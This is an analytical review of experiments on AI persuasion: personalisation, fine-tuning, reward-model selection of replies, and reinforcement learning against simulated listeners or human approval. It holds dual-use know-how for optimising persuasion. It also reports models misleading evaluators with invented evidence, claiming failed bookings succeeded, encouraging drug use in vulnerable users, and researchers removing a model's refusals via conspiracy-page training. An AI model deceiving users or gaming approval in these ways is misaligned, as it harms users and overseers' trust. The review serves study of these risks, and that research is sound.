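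Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30 out of 100 people agreed more after debating a human, the odds would be 30/70, or 0.43. Odds 81.2% higher would be 0.78, which corresponds to about 44 people out of 100, an increase of 14 people.

Salvi and colleagues also report that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human in 64.4% of pairs, excluding ties. This restates the odds of 1.812 as a percentage, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. Neither figure measures how far anyone's opinion moved.

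The 81.2% also combines two changes, because it compares a human opponent with an AI that has personal data. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without that data. The original article reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but an *Author Correction* in September 2026 fixed a calculation error, and the difference is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07). Personalisation raised the odds by an estimated 48.7% in the corrected analysis, with a margin of error from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase.

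On a common scale, this result no longer conflicts with the UK study. A standard approximation converts an odds ratio into a difference in standard deviations:

difference ≈ ln(odds ratio) / 1.81.

An odds ratio of 1.487 corresponds to a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. If people who start with the same opinion end up with opinions that vary by a standard deviation of 15 points, personalisation would add 3.3 points, with a margin of error from about −0.2 to 6.8. The UK estimate of 0.43 falls inside that range. The 15-point figure is an assumption, though the margins of error in the UK study imply something similar.

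With the same assumed spread, an experiment would need about 19,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. Salvi and colleagues averaged 75 people in each of their twelve conditions. Their result is compatible with a gain of several points or almost none, so the UK study gives a much better estimate of the typical benefit. The conversion is rough because the two experiments used different topics, formats and models.

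### Matching a message to personality

Experiments that use psychological profiles have more often found a benefit. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, or about 255 each. Messages that ChatGPT matched to the recipient's psychological profile were more influential than unpersonalised messages. Noels and colleagues note that the effects on how much people would pay or donate, which some of the studies measured, were smaller and less consistent than the effects on how persuasive people thought the messages were.

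*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found, in four studies, that people rated political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found in three further studies that the advantage persisted despite pop-up warnings about targeting. But these studies measured ratings of persuasiveness, which predicted changes of opinion poorly in the persona experiments.

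The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on the comparison message. Simchon and colleagues compared matched advertisements with both unpersonalised and mismatched ones. A message written for the wrong personality may be less persuasive than a generic one. If so, the gap between matched and mismatched versions exaggerates what a campaign would gain by tailoring. GPT-4's partisan messages about vaccine mandates seemed to follow this pattern.

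Advertising studies tend to favour tailoring and policy studies do not, perhaps because their generic messages differ in quality, although the difference in what they measured could also be responsible. A short advertisement may contain little argument, so an appeal to the reader's curiosity could be the most interesting thing in it. A generic GPT-4 essay already contains several good arguments, and a tailored version has to be more persuasive than that. Even in advertising, the choice of trait matters. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment in which matching product advertisements to openness raised people's intention to buy, while matching them to neuroticism did not.

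### Personal details and a person's own reasons

Experiments often group demographic details, such as age and education, together with people's own explanations of their views as "personalisation". The two could have very different value to a persuader. Someone who opposes a carbon tax might explain that they worry about heating their home, a reason that would be hard to infer from their age and education.

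*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) added five demographic details and a short personality test to the prompts of GPT-4o-mini, a small model. The model had the participant's opinion and a brief statement of it in every debate, including those the paper calls "simple", so the experiment tested whether a personal profile adds anything once the model knows what a person thinks. Participants moved towards the model's side in 34.0% of the personalised debates and 42.7% of the simple ones. Only 33 people took part, so each figure has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and the experiment can't show whether the profile helped or harmed.

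Tailoring can reduce the amount of argument in a message or conversation of limited length. Timm and colleagues noticed that the model used much of the space in its personalised replies to empathise and restate the participant's view, which left less room for facts. The assistant in the flood-barrier experiment similarly used extra words on analogies from people's jobs, and the personalised chatbot in Doudkin and colleagues' study used the first two of its five rounds to ask about age, hobbies and similar details.

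Timm and colleagues had more success, at 51.0%, with a system of three model instances. The first suggested how to approach the participant, the second invented statistics to support that approach, and the third wrote the reply. Noels and colleagues take this as a sign that personalisation works best when it guides another technique. But the system also had extra planning steps and was allowed to fabricate evidence, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the simple debates. In the UK study, telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive.

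Answering people's own reasons seems more promising. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 responded to participants' own arguments for a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 21%, and the effect persisted for two months. That figure is for the whole conversation, so the share that came from tailoring is unknown. The first study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the cleanest test of using people's stated reasons. Adding those reasons to the prompt increased persuasion by less than a point, but participants could also give them in the chat, which would have reduced the value of supplying them beforehand.

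### Tailoring that remains untested

Noels and colleagues argue that asking whether personalisation works is less useful than asking which kind works best. A system with personal information can always ignore it and send the generic message, so the best personalised system cannot be worse than the best generic one. How much better it could be depends on how much people differ in what persuades them. As an invented example, suppose evidence works best for four listeners in five, while stories work 3 points better for the other one. A system that always chose the better approach for each listener would gain only 0.6 points on average over one that gave everyone evidence.

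Some evidence suggests that such differences are small. When Argyle and colleagues divided participants by their initial opinion, the four approaches generally remained about equally persuasive within each group. But they had too few participants to draw fine distinctions, and initial opinion is only one way in which listeners differ.

None of these experiments tested a system that had learned which strategy works for which listener. The reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues used personal details, but all its candidate replies came from one prompt, so it could not switch from evidence to stories for a particular listener. The mega prompt let the model switch strategies, but the model had to choose without data on how similar people had responded.

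Such data can help when the messages already exist. Timm and colleagues cite work by Tappin and colleagues in which messages targeted by a few demographic details were 70% more effective than the single best message for everyone. Argyle and colleagues cite the same work among evidence that targeting has limited value, so it is not a clear success. Tappin and colleagues measured what worked for each group before choosing what to send, which most of the language-model experiments did not do.

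Researchers also need to directly compare a single message that answers the reader's own written objections with a strong generic message. Argyle and colleagues tailored their messages to demographic and political characteristics, while Hackenburg and colleagues used people's stated reasons only in conversations.

Argyle and colleagues also suggest that some hard-to-obtain piece of background information might matter more than the details they used, and that repeated contact might have effects that a single session does not. Participants in these experiments supplied a few survey answers and usually had only one conversation on a given issue. No model had access to a person's private messages or to months of earlier chats, and none could adjust its approach based on which of its past arguments had changed that person's mind.

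## Can a model be trained on records of real people changing their minds?

In most of the experiments so far, the models had no record of which arguments had moved real people. Hackenburg and colleagues created one in their first study, which ran from December 2024 to January 2025. It contained tens of thousands of conversations on British political issues, with each participant's attitude measured before and after. The researchers used these conversations to train models in two ways, and began testing the results on people in March 2025. In the first method, a model learned to imitate the most persuasive conversations. In the second, a separate model learned to predict how persuasive a conversation would be, and used its predictions to choose between possible replies.

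### Imitating the most persuasive conversations

Attitudes are easier to change in some people and on some issues, so a large change doesn't by itself make a conversation a good example. The researchers therefore predicted each participant's final attitude from their starting attitude, their confidence in it, the issue, its importance to them and their background. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people ended up furthest above the prediction. They had already discarded all conversations with six weak models, whose average effect was smaller than that of GPT-4o's static message. These two steps left 10,302 conversations, and the researchers used 9,270 for training and the rest to check it.

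They then fine-tuned two openly available Meta models on these examples: Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, and Llama 3.1 405B, which is about fifty times larger.

The difficulty with this method is that people's answers are noisy. The margins of error in the study imply that final attitudes varied around such predictions with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Much of that variation has nothing to do with the model's words, since people differ in openness and mark scales carelessly. On a bell curve, the top quarter lies 1.27 standard deviations above the average, so the chosen conversations ended about 19 points higher than predicted. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the real quality of the conversations varied by only 2 points. The chosen ones would then be better than average by

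1.27 × 2² / 15 = 0.34 points.

Even a perfect imitation of them would gain only a third of a point, because most of the 19 points would come from differences between listeners. If real quality varied by 4 points, the possible gain would be 1.4 points.

### Predicting how a conversation will end

For the second method, the researchers turned GPT-4o into a reward model by using OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train it on 56,283 conversations from the first study, both failures and successes. They cut each conversation into partial versions, one ending after the first turn, one after the second and so on, and trained the model to predict the final persuasive impact from each version. The reward model could therefore make a prediction at every turn, but each conversation supplied only one measured change in attitude, because nobody had asked participants for their attitude during the chat.

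The researchers also trained the reward model to predict whether the participant had marked the latest message with a thumbs-up, what the participant would write next, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. These extra tasks were meant to keep the model from fitting the noisy attitude scores too closely.

In the live experiment, the reward model chose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. Choosing between replies is in one respect easier than predicting an attitude, because the reward model only has to get the differences between candidates right. All the candidates are for the same person at the same point in the conversation, so a stubborn listener makes every one of them less likely to persuade.

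### What each method added

The second study tested the two methods separately and together on both Llama models. The table shows the persuasive effect of each version as the percentage-point difference from the control group.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| No training for persuasion | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Selection by the reward model | 8.97 | 9.76 |
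| Fine-tuning and selection | 9.07 | 9.93 |

Across both models, selection added 2.32 points (margin of error 1.89 to 2.75). Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which is not statistically significant (−0.17 to 0.69), and did not noticeably change the benefit of selection. The fine-tuning result fits the calculation above, in which copying the best conversations could gain about a third of a point.

The test may have been slightly unfair to fine-tuning. The design description mentions the eight strategy prompts only for the Llama versions without fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned versions received just the plain instruction to be persuasive, they were at a disadvantage of about half a point, the margin by which the eight prompts together beat the plain one in this study. Fine-tuning would still be well behind selection after correcting for this.

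With selection, the Llama models made 1.15 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, and a slightly larger share of their claims were inaccurate. Participants reported learning about 3 points more on a 100-point scale. But the additional claims probably explain only a small part of the gain in persuasion. Across the study's prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 claims would account for 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model may also have given higher scores to replies with more relevant claims or better answers to what the participant had just said.

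### Where the 51% comes from

According to the study's abstract, post-training increased persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". This appears to be the gain from selection for the small Llama model, whose persuasiveness rose by 3.04 points, from 5.93 to 8.97. The same calculation gives 28% for the large Llama model.

The University of Oxford press release *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* credits the 51% to "supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling" together, but in the experiment selection alone produced it. Fine-tuning alone raised the small model's effect by 13%, a difference that could be due to chance.

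In the announcement, Hackenburg also says that very small, widely available models can be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. With selection, the 8B model did match the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 in the same study. But the small model only wrote the candidate replies. A version of GPT-4o, running on OpenAI's computers, scored 12 or more of them at every turn, so the experiment doesn't show that a laptop could run the whole system. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people with little computing power might use such methods to get around the safeguards on commercial models. Doing so without a commercial model would require the scorer to be openly available too, and the study reports results only for the GPT-4o scorer.

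The small model was also not very persuasive to begin with. The researchers had trained it for conversation themselves on 100,000 general dialogues instead of using Meta's chat version. In the first study, Qwen1.5-72B had an effect of 6.26 points with the researchers' training and 8.68 points with its developer's. A Llama model with Meta's full post-training might likewise have been more persuasive from the start and gained less from selection.

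### Smaller gains on frontier models

The researchers could not fine-tune the closed commercial models in the same way, but they could still choose among several candidate replies from a model at each turn. The second study used 12 candidates per turn and the third used 20.

| Model | Study | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Second | 8.38 | 8.09 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Second | 8.55 | 8.40 |
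| GPT-4.5 | Second | 11.44 | 11.50 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Third | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | Third | 9.05 | 9.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | Third | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Third | 11.76 | 12.74 |

Selection made no difference on average in the second study (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. The combined estimate is 0.63 points (margin of error 0.21 to 1.05), an improvement of about 6% on these models' average effect of 9.8 points. The two results are compatible because the second study was small and could have missed a gain of 0.80 points.

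In the third study, the gains were largest for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, which were already the best persuaders. Each gain has a margin of error of nearly a point, so the order may be due to chance. Still, nothing in the results suggests that selection stops working once a model is persuasive enough. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the average gain was also small because commercial post-training makes a model's replies more alike, which leaves the scorer less to choose from.

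### Why variety and accuracy matter more than numbers

The earlier formula for best-of-n selection shows how much this would matter. If s is the spread of the candidates' true effects and r is the scorer's accuracy, the expected gain is 1.63 × r × s when choosing from 12 candidates and 3.24 × r × s when choosing from 1,000.

The formula can also give r × s from a measured gain. If the whole conversation is treated as a single choice, the Llama models' gain of 2.32 points implies that r × s was about 1.4. The study doesn't report r and s separately, but s = 3.5 points and r = 0.4 would fit. The next table starts from these assumed values and changes one thing at a time, except in the last row.

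| Case | s | r | n | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.5 | 0.4 | 12 | 2.3 |
| Twice as many candidates | 3.5 | 0.4 | 24 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 candidates | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| Replies twice as varied | 7 | 0.4 | 12 | 4.6 |
| Scorer twice as accurate | 3.5 | 0.8 | 12 | 4.6 |
| Very similar replies | 1 | 0.4 | 12 | 0.7 |
| Very similar replies, 1,000 candidates | 1 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 1.3 |

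Doubling the variety of the replies, or the accuracy of the scorer, helps as much as writing 83 times as many candidates. A model whose replies are very similar gains less from 1,000 candidates than a more varied model gains from 12.

The gain of 0.7 points for very similar replies is close to what the researchers found for commercial models, so their explanation is plausible. However, a less accurate reward model would produce the same result, and this one may have been worse at judging replies from GPT-4.5 or Grok-3 because it had learned from conversations with older or smaller models.

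The figures for 1,000 candidates are probably too high, because the formula assumes that the scorer is as reliable for extreme scores as for ordinary ones. A pool that large is likely to contain some replies that the scorer badly overrates, perhaps because they contain a phrase that happened to occur in successful conversations, and these will tend to get the highest scores.

A scorer can help choose between replies even if it is bad at predicting an individual's final attitude. With the assumed values, the part of its score that differs between replies would correlate with people's final attitudes at only about 0.4 × 3.5 / 15 = 0.09. That would explain less than 1% of the variation, but using the score to choose replies would add 2.3 points to the average effect. Learning such a weak relationship takes a lot of data, which is one reason to expect that more conversations would give a better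 scorer.

The existing data also contain few conversations on most positions. About 26,000 of the first study's persuasive conversations covered 697 positions, or some 37 each, while the other 23,000 covered only ten. A campaign focused on a single referendum could collect thousands of conversations on that question and might get a much more accurate reward model for it. However, the later studies reused the 697 positions the reward model was trained on, so its value on an unfamiliar issue is unknown.

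### Why the researchers call the gain a lower bound

Because the scorer chose only among replies to the same prompt, the researchers could separate the effect of selection from the effect of the prompt. But this also gave the scorer less variety to choose from, and they expect a scorer choosing across prompts to do better.

They are probably right, but the improvement from this change alone could be small. The average effects of the eight prompts differed from one another with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Adding that to an assumed spread of 3.5 points within each prompt gives a total spread of

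√(3.5² + 1.2²) = 3.7 points,

which raises the expected gain from 2.3 points to 2.4. The change matters more when a model's replies to a single prompt are very similar. If they vary by only 1 point, mixing the prompts raises the spread to about 1.6 and the gain from 0.7 points to 1.0.

A campaign could get much of this benefit without a scorer by always using the information prompt, which did about 2 points better than the average of all eight. Choosing across prompts would have to beat that, which it could do if the best strategy depends on the listener or the moment, for instance if a story works better once someone has rejected a statistic. The study didn't test this, and the small benefit of personalisation suggests that adapting to the listener, at least, may not add much.

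### Choosing replies and planning conversations

Selecting one reply at a time has a deeper limitation. The reward model predicts how the conversation will end, but it learned from conversations in which untrained models wrote all the later turns. It therefore predicts as if the rest of the chat will go much as those did.

A reward model will underrate the first step of a good plan if the plan was rarely completed in its training data. For example, asking a homeowner about their heating bills might help only if the model uses the answer two turns later to calculate the savings from insulation. If the models in the training data seldom followed up in this way, such questions will rarely have helped to persuade anyone, and the reward model will rate them poorly.

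Selection also depends on the right reply being among the candidates. Suppose a plan needs three unusual replies in a row, and the model writes each of them 5% of the time. The chance that a given one appears among 12 candidates is 46%. The chance that all three appear when needed is about 10%, and the scorer must still pick each one.

Reinforcement learning could in principle overcome both problems, if it rewarded the model for the result of the whole conversation. Asking about the heating bills and following up on the answer would then become more common together. Each round of training would also produce new conversations, in which different openings might work. Hackenburg and colleagues did the equivalent of about one round. They estimated which replies had led to good outcomes under the old models and chose replies accordingly, but they didn't use the resulting conversations to train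 a better persuader or scorer.

The main obstacle is that feedback from people is expensive. If the standard deviation is 15 points, a researcher needs about 3,500 conversations with each of two versions of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between them. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to compare every version so precisely, because it can pool weak evidence from many conversations. But it usually takes many rounds, and each new conversation takes a paid participant several minutes. Researchers can avoid much of this cost by training against a reward model or a simulated listener, but the persuader may learn to exploit the substitute's mistakes.

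A brief search of preprints from October 2025 onwards found no study that used measured changes in real people's beliefs as the reward for reinforcement learning. The debt-collection system mentioned earlier aimed at repayment, a behaviour rather than a belief. Companies and governments could have done such work without publishing it.

Better measurement could make this kind of training more efficient. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) presents a web-based platform that records people's beliefs throughout a conversation, not just before and after it. The researchers also label each of the persuader's messages by its use of logic, emotion and credibility. They found that people fell into two groups with different patterns of change over the conversation. The platform is a tool for studying persuasion, but records like these could also help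 train models. When a seven-turn conversation yields only one final score, a learning system has to work out which replies made the difference, whereas a rating after each turn would link each reply to its own result. However, frequent questions might make people more aware that someone is trying to persuade them, or more inclined to stick to their last answer.

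## What happens when models are trained on simulated listeners or on human approval?

Training against a simulated listener avoids the expense of paying people and the risk that repeated questions will affect their answers. Researchers can copy the listener mid-conversation, ask the copy whether it is starting to agree, and then delete it, so the question doesn't affect the rest of the conversation. They can also study harmful persuasion without exposing anyone to it.

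### How the training works

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 1,800 invented situations in areas such as healthcare, personal finance and education. The model went through the set twice, holding four conversations about each situation each time, for a total of 14,400 conversations. At nine minutes each, the average in the UK study, these would have taken paid participants about 2,160 hours.

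The listener was a larger model, Qwen3-14B, with a hidden profile. One listener might reject anything that felt like pressure, while another might see the proposal as a threat to their identity. If the persuader used the same strategy more than twice without progress, the listener was to resist it permanently. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The persuader and the listener talk for up to six turns.
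2. The listener accepts the proposal, accepts it on one condition, rejects it or reaches no decision.
3. The persuader earns 3 points for acceptance and 1 for conditional acceptance, and loses 1 for no decision and 3 for rejection. A third model adjusts this by up to 2 points for the quality of the strategy.
4. The training program compares the four conversations about the same situation and makes the wording of the better ones more likely.

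Suppose the four conversations earn 3, 1, −1 and −1 points. Their average is 0.5, so the first two count as better than expected and the other two as worse. All four had the same listener profile, so the difficulty of the situation doesn't affect the comparison.

Liu and colleagues also rewarded individual turns. After each reply, they put three yes-or-no questions to a copy of the listener, for example whether it was more open to the proposal than before. They took the probability of "yes" minus that of "no" for each question and averaged the results, which gives a belief score B between −1 and 1. The reward for turn t was

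(B at turn t − B at turn t−1) / 2.

A message that raises the score from −0.4 to 0.2 therefore earns 0.3. Rewarding the change stops the persuader from earning points just because a listener was receptive from the start.

The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new situations, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn reward and 25.8% for the best of five models not trained for this task. Those five included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but not Anthropic's or OpenAI's strongest model.

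Rejections were rare for every model, at 4% to 11%, and the models differed mainly in how many conversations ended without a decision. Training may therefore have taught the persuader to bring conversations to a decision more than to overcome firm opposition. Some of the gain could also come from learning the simulation's rules. For instance, the listener was instructed to check whether the persuader had made a concrete request, and a model can learn to make one over thousands of practice conversations.

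### The prosecutor and the judge

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) based its simulated listener on Bayesian persuasion, a theory that economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. The theory describes how far someone can influence a perfectly rational listener by choosing what information to provide, without lying.

In their best-known example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts the guilty 30%.

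The prosecutor can win more convictions by choosing a less precise investigation. Suppose there are 100 defendants, and the investigation flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The other 40 are certainly innocent and go free. The judge knows how the investigation works and draws the correct conclusion from each result, yet convicts twice as many people as are guilty.

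The judge's beliefs still have to average to the starting belief:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

This rule also limits convictions to 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of defendants, because each conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5 and the average belief must stay at 0.3. If only 10% of defendants were guilty, the limit would be 20%.

So selective information can greatly change a rational listener's decisions, but it can't raise their average belief. People in persuasion experiments do shift towards the persuader's side on average. One likely reason is that, unlike the judge, they don't know how the persuader chose its facts and so can't allow for what it left out.

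### A small model trained against a larger one

Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B, a very small open model, to argue for controversial claims. They took about 2,700 claims from existing collections of human debates. Llama 3.1 8B played the listener and rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the rating rose over three rounds of conversation, for the listener used in training and for two others.

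| Listener | Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | Llama 3.2 3B, best trained version | DeepSeek-R1, not trained for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

Training raised the model's score with the training listener by 0.17 points, about 3% of the scale. The trained model was still far less persuasive than DeepSeek-R1, one of the most capable models in early 2025, and slightly less persuasive than an untrained Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.42. With a single message instead of a conversation, training added only 0.04 points.

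The improvement carried over to the other listeners, which suggests that the model had not simply learned one listener's quirks. But replacing the Llama listener with Mistral raised the untrained model's score by 1.13 points, more than six times what training added. A simulated persuasiveness score therefore depends heavily on which model plays the listener.

The experiment also departs from the theory, in which the prosecutor has to report the investigation's result truthfully. Nothing stopped the persuading model from inventing evidence. The listener's prompt nevertheless said that the persuader "still uses the information objectively".

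These listeners were probably easier to persuade than a rational judge. On a scale of seven evenly spaced answers, a persuader cannot raise a rational listener's average rating by a full point, because it gains only by moving beliefs just over the boundary between two answers. DeepSeek-R1 raised all three listeners' ratings by more than that. The claims might have been better supported than the listeners had assumed, but more likely the listeners did not discount one-sided arguments enough.

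Cheng and You recruited 45 people to judge the simulated listener, but did not test whether the trained model could persuade them. The participants read 149 of the listener's conversations with DeepSeek-R1 and considered the direction of the listener's opinion changes reasonable in 77% to 85% of cases, depending on the round. A change can seem reasonable to an observer even if few people would have made it.

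### Simulated donors and real readers

In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) tried to train a fundraising system that adapts to each donor's personality. The system chooses among 27 strategies, such as an appeal to logic or to the charity's credibility, and then usually retrieves a suitable sentence from a collection of 1,017 real fundraising conversations. It does not write its own arguments. After each exchange, it estimates the donor's personality as a list of 81 numbers, which it uses to help choose the next strategy.

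A Mistral model simulated the donors, and the system was trained on 1,000 conversations with them. Its reward depended on whether the donor agreed to donate and on the predicted amount, with a penalty if the donor agreed and then backed out. The researchers report that the personality estimates increased the total reward, and that the penalty made donors back out less often and slightly raised the simulated donations.

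In one of the paper's example conversations, the simulated donor slips into the fundraiser's role. When asked how much it would give, it suggests $2, asks whether that would "feel comfortable for you today", and explains how many children the money would feed. The system still labels the reply as an offer to donate. A persuader trained on such replies could earn rewards for confusing the listener.

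*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) measured how training affected models' ability to persuade people. Its 835 American participants read short texts on ten issues, such as whether to expand the Supreme Court, and rated their agreement before and after each one. The models had trained on arguments rated in earlier research by people rather than simulated listeners.

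The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive texts, so they first trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, which made it comply. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments and finally used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two examples, here the argument that had changed more minds. The table gives the average change in agreement on the study's own scale, not in percentage points.

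| Text | Change in agreement | Difference from neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 | 0.00 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 | 0.05 |
| The same model after persuasive fine-tuning | 0.178 | 0.12 |
| The same model after preference optimisation | 0.185 | 0.13 |

Persuasive fine-tuning clearly helped (P = 0.006). Dalmiere and colleagues report a 73% gain, but this includes the change that also occurred with neutral text. After subtracting that change, the effect was about 2.6 times as large as it was before fine-tuning. Preference optimisation added almost nothing, although the margin of error allows for a gain of up to about 0.06.

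This seems to conflict with the UK study, in which fine-tuning barely helped. The comparison model may explain the difference. No participants read texts from a Llama model without the conspiracy training. That training may have made the model's arguments worse, so some of the gain from persuasive fine-tuning could be a recovery of lost ability.

GPT-4's result is also hard to explain, since its messages shifted opinions by several points in other experiments. The researchers measured change as later agreement minus earlier agreement. If GPT-4 sometimes argued against a proposal, the shifts for and against would have cancelled out.

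### Learning to win approval

A model can become more persuasive without anyone intending it. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a reward model to predict which answers people approve of, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, this training also rewards the language model for sounding right, even when it is wrong.

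Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their two models had about seven billion parameters each and were weak by current standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the output was correct, and paid them more for correct judgements. Readers had three minutes per question, and students had ten.

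The training increased approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the answers. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
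| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by eye but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward had probably made the models more misleading.

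Here the persuasion worked on people, including some with a financial reason to resist it. But they were judging factual questions under a three-minute limit, and few could have read the whole passage in that time. Someone with a settled political opinion has more grounds to doubt a plausible argument than an evaluator with no view yet.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B over repeated rounds on its replies and the thumbs-up or thumbs-down each received from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded or suggest the trip was a bad idea. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the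 dangers, and more users went ahead.

The smoking result depends on the simulation's assumption that users who make the harmful choice enjoy it and then rate the model more highly. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

They then made only some users vulnerable. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use and other harmful behaviour in the users who would reward it, even when these were only 2% of the total, while giving the others sound advice. It could tell the two groups apart from background details in each user's profile. If 98% of users approve of sound advice and 2% approve only of encouragement, giving everyone sound advice earns 98% approval, but giving each group what it approves of can earn 100%.

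This model learned which approach worked on which users, unlike the models in most of the personalisation experiments with people. Its tailoring had a large effect, though only on simulated users.

The usual safeguards helped little. In the therapy setting, the harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data in some runs. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the booking data, the persuader stopped giving users false information about bookings but steered them away from booking instead. Williams and colleagues also trained over up to ten steps of conversation, but this was unstable and did not make the behaviour significantly more harmful than training over one or two. That was a limit of their 2024 method, and Liu and colleagues have since trained over six turns.

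### Competing for buyers, votes and attention

Training models for market success rewards persuasion more directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In the more successful of the two training methods they tested, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both versions.

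The next table shows the results of that method. A model that had not improved would win 50% of contests against its untrained version. The last two columns give the share of texts that GPT-4o judged to misrepresent the product or spread disinformation.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
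| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou report that false content increased even though they had instructed the models to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts, which the paper reports as a 188.6% increase. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs gains with harms that came from a different training method or model.

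The false statements explain little of the models' success. A falsehood that turned an even contest into a certain win would raise that post's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. Qwen wrote about 3 more false posts in every 100, so falsehoods could account for at most 1.6 points of its 7.5-point gain. The rest probably came from more appealing writing, or from exaggerations that GPT-4o did not label as false.

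El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time, so the effect of training against simulated buyers carried over to people almost exactly. But nobody bought anything, so the result doesn't show that the preferred pitches would sell more. The researchers report no test on people for the campaign statements.

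### Do the same words move models and people?

The main objection to simulated listeners is that a persuader may learn what moves other models and not what moves people. The earlier formula for choosing the best of several replies gives a rough idea of the possible loss, because a simulated listener is in effect a scorer. If training raises the effect on simulated listeners by k standard deviations, the expected gain with people is about

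r × s × k,

where s is the spread of the replies' effects on people and r is the correlation between the effects on people and on models. Suppose training raises the simulated effect by 20 points, and that replies vary by 10 points in their effect on models and 3.5 in their effect on people. With r = 0.3, the gain with people would be 0.3 × 3.5 × 2 = 2.1 points. With r = 0, it would be nothing, however impressive the simulated result. All these values are invented.

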